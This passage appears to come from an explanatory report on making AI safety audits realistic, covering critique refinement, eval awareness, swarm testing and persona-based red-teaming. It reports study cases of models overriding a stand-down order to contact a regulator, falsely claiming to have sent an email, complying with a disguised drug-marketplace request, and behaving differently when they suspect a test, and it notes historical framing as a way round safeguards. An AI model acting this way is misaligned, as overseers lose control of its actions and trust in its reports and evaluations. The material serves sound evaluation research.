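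They tried to separate the two sources of suspicion. They gave Petri a close imitation of the instructions and tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had it re-create ordinary tasks from their colleagues' real coding sessions. When models compared a real session with a simulated one, the best was right about which was which 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But all the models rated sabotage scenarios in the same simulated setting as more test-like than the real sessions.

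A filter based on such comparisons would therefore pass the bug fixes and reject the sabotage scenarios.

### Spending more computation on realism

Petri's classifier asks for a rewrite only when something looks wrong. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, rewrite everything the auditor does, using a method they call critique refinement:

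1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user's message or the result of a tool call.
2. A separate copy of the target model criticises the draft, pointing out what makes it look like a test.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and picks the one that looks more like real use.

The main experiment put four drafts of each action through two rounds of this process, then compared the winners in a knockout tournament. The table shows the realism win rate, as judged by the target model, and its last column shows the direction of change in the overall score for concerning behaviour.

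| Target | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The audits became more realistic for every model, but were still ranked as less realistic than real use in most comparisons. Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated the test of ordinary coding tasks on newer models. Even with the better of their methods, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 ranked the re-created session as more realistic than the original less than 20% of the time. The near-chance result from the UK institute may therefore not hold for newer models, although the two studies used different simulations and measures.

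The researchers looked into why GPT-5.5's score fell while the other models' scores rose. The audits had changed in much the same way for every model they examined, becoming longer, more gradual and less openly harmful, but the models responded differently to these changes.

GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the standard audits was often drastic action under pressure. In one scenario it monitored emissions at a power station and found that managers were misreporting them. It was told to stand down, and then that a false report would go to the regulator within the hour. It overrode the order and alerted the regulator. In the realistic version, no false report was under way and the plant manager was still reachable. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the authorised channel and left the rest to management. The situation that had triggered the drastic action never arose, so the realistic audit can't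 show whether GPT-5.5 would still have taken that action.

Sonnet 4.6 complied with harmful requests more often when they looked routine. In one standard audit, the instructions openly described an illegal drug marketplace, and Sonnet refused to help nine times. In the realistic version, the instructions read like those for ordinary shop software, and the user wrote like a customer. Sonnet searched for sellers and returned a ranked list, then said in the next turn that it should have refused. The number of Sonnet transcripts that scored high for this group of behaviours rose from 4 to 19.

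Opus 4.8 more often misreported its own work, for example by saying it had sent an email when it had no tool to send one. The standard audits of the same scenarios were too short and had too few tools for this to happen.

It is safer to run both the standard and the realistic audits, because a developer using only the realistic ones would have seen much less of GPT-5.5's behaviour under pressure, and one using only the standard ones would have missed many of Opus 4.8's false reports.

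### How realism pulls a test off course

Critique refinement also made the audits follow their seed instructions less closely. Adherence for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, much more than for the other models. In a few of its audits, routine work used up all the turns and the intended test was never reached.

In these audits, GPT-5.5 was the target, the critic and the judge that picked between drafts. The researchers gave each role in turn to Opus 4.8, using the ten seeds most prone to drift. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. Its critiques mentioned the specific purpose of the audit 49% of the time, compared with about 9% for GPT-5.5. A critic asked only what looks fake will tend to advise removing the incriminating email, because such emails are rare.

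This drift doesn't explain the fall in GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour. On a ten-point scale, the score fell by 0.42 in audits that stayed close to their seeds and by 0.43 overall.

Another risk of letting the target's own copies decide what is realistic is that they could deliberately advise against scenarios the target would fail. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but didn't investigate in depth. The shop has a milder version of the problem if it uses one language model for both the assistant and the filter, since a message that confuses the model in one role may confuse it in the other.

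To use the extra computation for more attempts instead, the researchers raised the limit from 30 turns to 235 and let the auditor go back and try again, which typically gave five to nine attempts per audit. For all three models in this comparison, the attempt with the most concerning behaviour scored higher than the critique-refined audit, but it was much less realistic.

Some of that advantage comes from picking the highest of several scores, which would raise the result even if every attempt were equally good. Later attempts also followed their seeds less closely. Among attempts that stayed close to the seed, the most concerning one scored 0.36 for Sonnet 4.6, against 0.35 for critique refinement. The researchers recommend extra attempts for testers who want to find as much misbehaviour as possible, and realistic audits for those who worry that a model is gaming the test.

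### Whether realism raises or lowers the failure rate

Testers often assume that a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. If so, more realistic tests should reveal more misbehaviour. The results for the two Claude models fit this assumption. So does a result for Haiku 4.5, whose score for concerning behaviour rose from 23% to 36% under another version of critique refinement.

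The post *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports the opposite for Gemini, which sometimes took undesired actions while reasoning that its environment was contrived. It often treated the scenario as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, as in capture-the-flag contests, where security specialists break into practice systems. Other times it saw the scenario as a simulation without consequences and played along. A more realistic test would remove these reasons to misbehave, so the measured rate of misbehavior would fall.

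Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar in which sabotage fell to nearly zero. But that study both made the environments more realistic and reduced the nudges to misbehave, so realism may not explain the whole drop. In the coding audits by Kissane and colleagues, the rate of cheating did not clearly change as realism increased.

These findings can all be true of different models and kinds of misbehaviour. They also mix the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested with the effect of changed events, because making a scenario realistic usually changes what happens in it. The power station scenario became more believable partly because nobody was falsifying a report at that moment. To measure the effect of suspicion alone, a tester would have to keep the events, pressure and opportunity the same and change only the details that give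 the test away. Without that comparison, testers can't correct the result of an unrealistic test by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

### Finding more bugs by leaving things out

A constraint does less damage if it applies to only some of the tests. Software testers use this idea in swarm testing, which *Swarm Testing* (Groce, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) introduced for random test generators. Testers usually let every random test include every feature of the input. In swarm testing, before generating a test or batch of tests, they toss a coin for each feature to decide whether to leave it out.

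Groce and colleagues explain the benefit with a stack, a list in which a program adds items at the top ("push") and removes them from the top ("pop"). Suppose the stack crashes if it has to hold more than 32 items. If a generator chooses pushes and pops with equal probability, the pops keep emptying the stack, and only about one test in 370,000 causes the crash. If a third of the tests contain only pushes, a third only pops and a third both, about one test in 16 causes the crash.

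Regehr points out in *Better Random Testing by Leaving Features Out* that leaving features out produces no test that the old generator couldn't have produced, but makes some tests far more common. Pops prevent the crash directly. Other features prevent it by taking up space, since if half the steps in a fixed-length test look at the top item, fewer are left for pushes.

The researchers compared the two approaches for a week on 17 versions of five C compilers, using a generator that its developers had tuned for years.

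| | All features allowed | Swarm testing |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 47,477 | 66,699 |
| Programs that crashed a compiler | 22,691 | 15,851 |
| Distinct ways to crash a compiler | 73 | 104 |

Swarm testing found 42% more distinct crashes, even though 30% fewer programs caused crashes. It also tried about 40% more programs in the week, which may explain part of the gain. One compiler had a bug that appeared only in programs with pointers and almost never in programs that also had arrays. It had another bug for which the reverse was true, so no single list of features would have been good for finding both.

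Leaving features out can also make a tester miss bugs. The two approaches together found 120 distinct crashes, including 16 that only the ordinary generator found. A bug that needs many features at once is harder to reach. If a bug needs *k* features and the tester makes *n* random selections, the chance that no selection includes all of them is (1 − 0.5ᵏ)ⁿ. With ten features and 1,000 selections, that is about 38%. Groce and colleagues suggest adding the selection with every feature as a precaution.

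The shop could have a suppressing feature without realising it. Most customers leave out the order number, so a realism rule might remove it from every generated message. If the assistant always asks which order the customer means when the number is missing, the shop will never see that it acts too soon on messages that include one. For each message, the shop can toss separate coins to decide whether to include an order number, pasted emails, a second order, a change of mind and a switch of language. About one message in eight will then combine pasted emails, a second order and a change of mind, and half of those will have an order number.

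### Asking the generator to write like an ordinary user

Testers can also constrain who seems to be writing. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, added personas to RainbowPlus, a red-teaming program that rewrites harmful requests to make them more likely to succeed. Some personas were expert attackers and others were regular AI users. GPT-4o rewrote the requests, answered them and judged the answers. Each method produced 2,000 prompts. Prompts that share fewer words get a higher variety score.

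| Method | Successful prompts | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 0.61 |
| With a political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| With a historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| With a stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| With a yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| With generated expert personas | 23% | 0.62 |
| With generated user personas | 15% | 0.67 |
| Generated user personas alone | 8% | 0.66 |

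The user personas produced more varied prompts than the corresponding experts, but fewer successes. They still did two percentage points better than RainbowPlus without a persona, though that difference could be due to chance.

A tester who chose a generator only by its success rate would pick the historical revisionist. Deng and colleagues think it did well because setting a request in an earlier era, such as the 1920s, gets past the model's safeguards. Many of its successes may therefore come from one weakness. In the compiler experiment, the approach that caused more crashes found fewer bugs, which is another reason to count distinct failures.

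The study is weak evidence about ordinary use because every persona had instructions to write something harmful. The yoga instructor, for example, is an attacker who uses a yoga instructor's vocabulary. The researchers say that the personas can be stereotyped and that the method isn't meant to imitate what real people with those backgrounds would do. The shop can also use personas to vary its test inputs, but it should give them ordinary customer goals, such as returning a coat.

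### Checking the constraints

One way for the shop to estimate what its constraints hide is to loosen them one at a time and see what each change lets in. Suppose a looser threshold makes the filter in the earlier example reject 80% of the implausible messages, 2% of the ordinary ones and 15% of the unusual ones. The engineers would have 287 more failures to check and would find 17 more real ones. Finding each extra real failure would take about five and a half hours of checking, compared with 37 minutes under the stricter filter. That may be too long to spend finding a wrong refund, but well worth it to find a failure that reveals a customer's address. Testers who use abstractive red-teaming could vary its threshold for innocent queries in the same way.

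Loosening one constraint may change nothing if another blocks the same messages. If the boots-and-coat message exceeds the generator's length limit and also scores badly on the filter, it gets through only when the shop relaxes both. After loosening each constraint separately, the shop should run some tests with all of them off.

The returns staff can also read a sample of what the filter rejects. In the example, it rejects 6,040 messages, of which 340 are plausible, so a clerk who reads 200 at random should find about 11 plausible ones. But few of these will be failures. If the shop first runs the rejected messages through a test copy of the assistant and gives the clerk 200 that failed, about three should be real failures. The shop should also include some messages that the filter accepted, without telling the clerk which they are, because people who know that a filter rejected a message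 may tend to agree with the filter.

If the clerk finds nothing plausible in 200 random rejects, then by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 90 plausible messages among the 6,040. The shop should also choose part of the sample from the lowest scores. Messages just below the threshold are the most likely to be plausible, but a filter's worst mistakes may be among the lowest scores.

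Past incidents make a good test because we know they can happen. The shop can collect the messages behind 50 old complaints and run them through the filter. If the filter rejects 12, it would probably hide similar failures in future. The shop should leave out any complaints the filter was trained on, since those will pass too easily.

The check also works for constraints inside a generator, where the tester asks whether the generator could have produced the incident. A developer of self-driving cars could ask whether its scenario rules allow a person to push a bicycle across the road, as in the fatal collision in Tempe. But a set of past incidents is biased towards failures that somebody noticed, and it can't include any from a new feature such as exchanges.

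The shop should compare how often the filter rejects messages from different groups of customers. A real customer's message is plausible by definition, so every rejection is a mistake. Suppose the filter rejects 6 of 200 messages from people writing in their first language and 22 of 200 from people writing in a second language. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, and the tests will include too few of the second group's messages, especially the oddest ones. Simulated customers already represent some groups of speakers poorly, so training the filter on simulated messages could widen the gap. The shop usually won't know which dialect a customer speaks and shouldn't guess from names, but it can pay people from different groups to write test messages.

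Finally, the shop can keep a small part of its testing unconstrained. If it sets aside 500 of the 10,000 messages for this, it should expect about 97 failures, of which six or seven are real and three are on unusual messages. The engineers can group the failures by apparent cause before reading them closely, then have the staff reword one from each group as a customer might. The shop should still record whether the filter would have rejected each message, but ignore this when choosing which ones to test. One batch contains too few real failures to measure precisely what share the filter hides. After 20 batches the shop would have about 132, and if the filter would have rejected 28 of them, the shop could estimate that it hides roughly a fifth of real failures.
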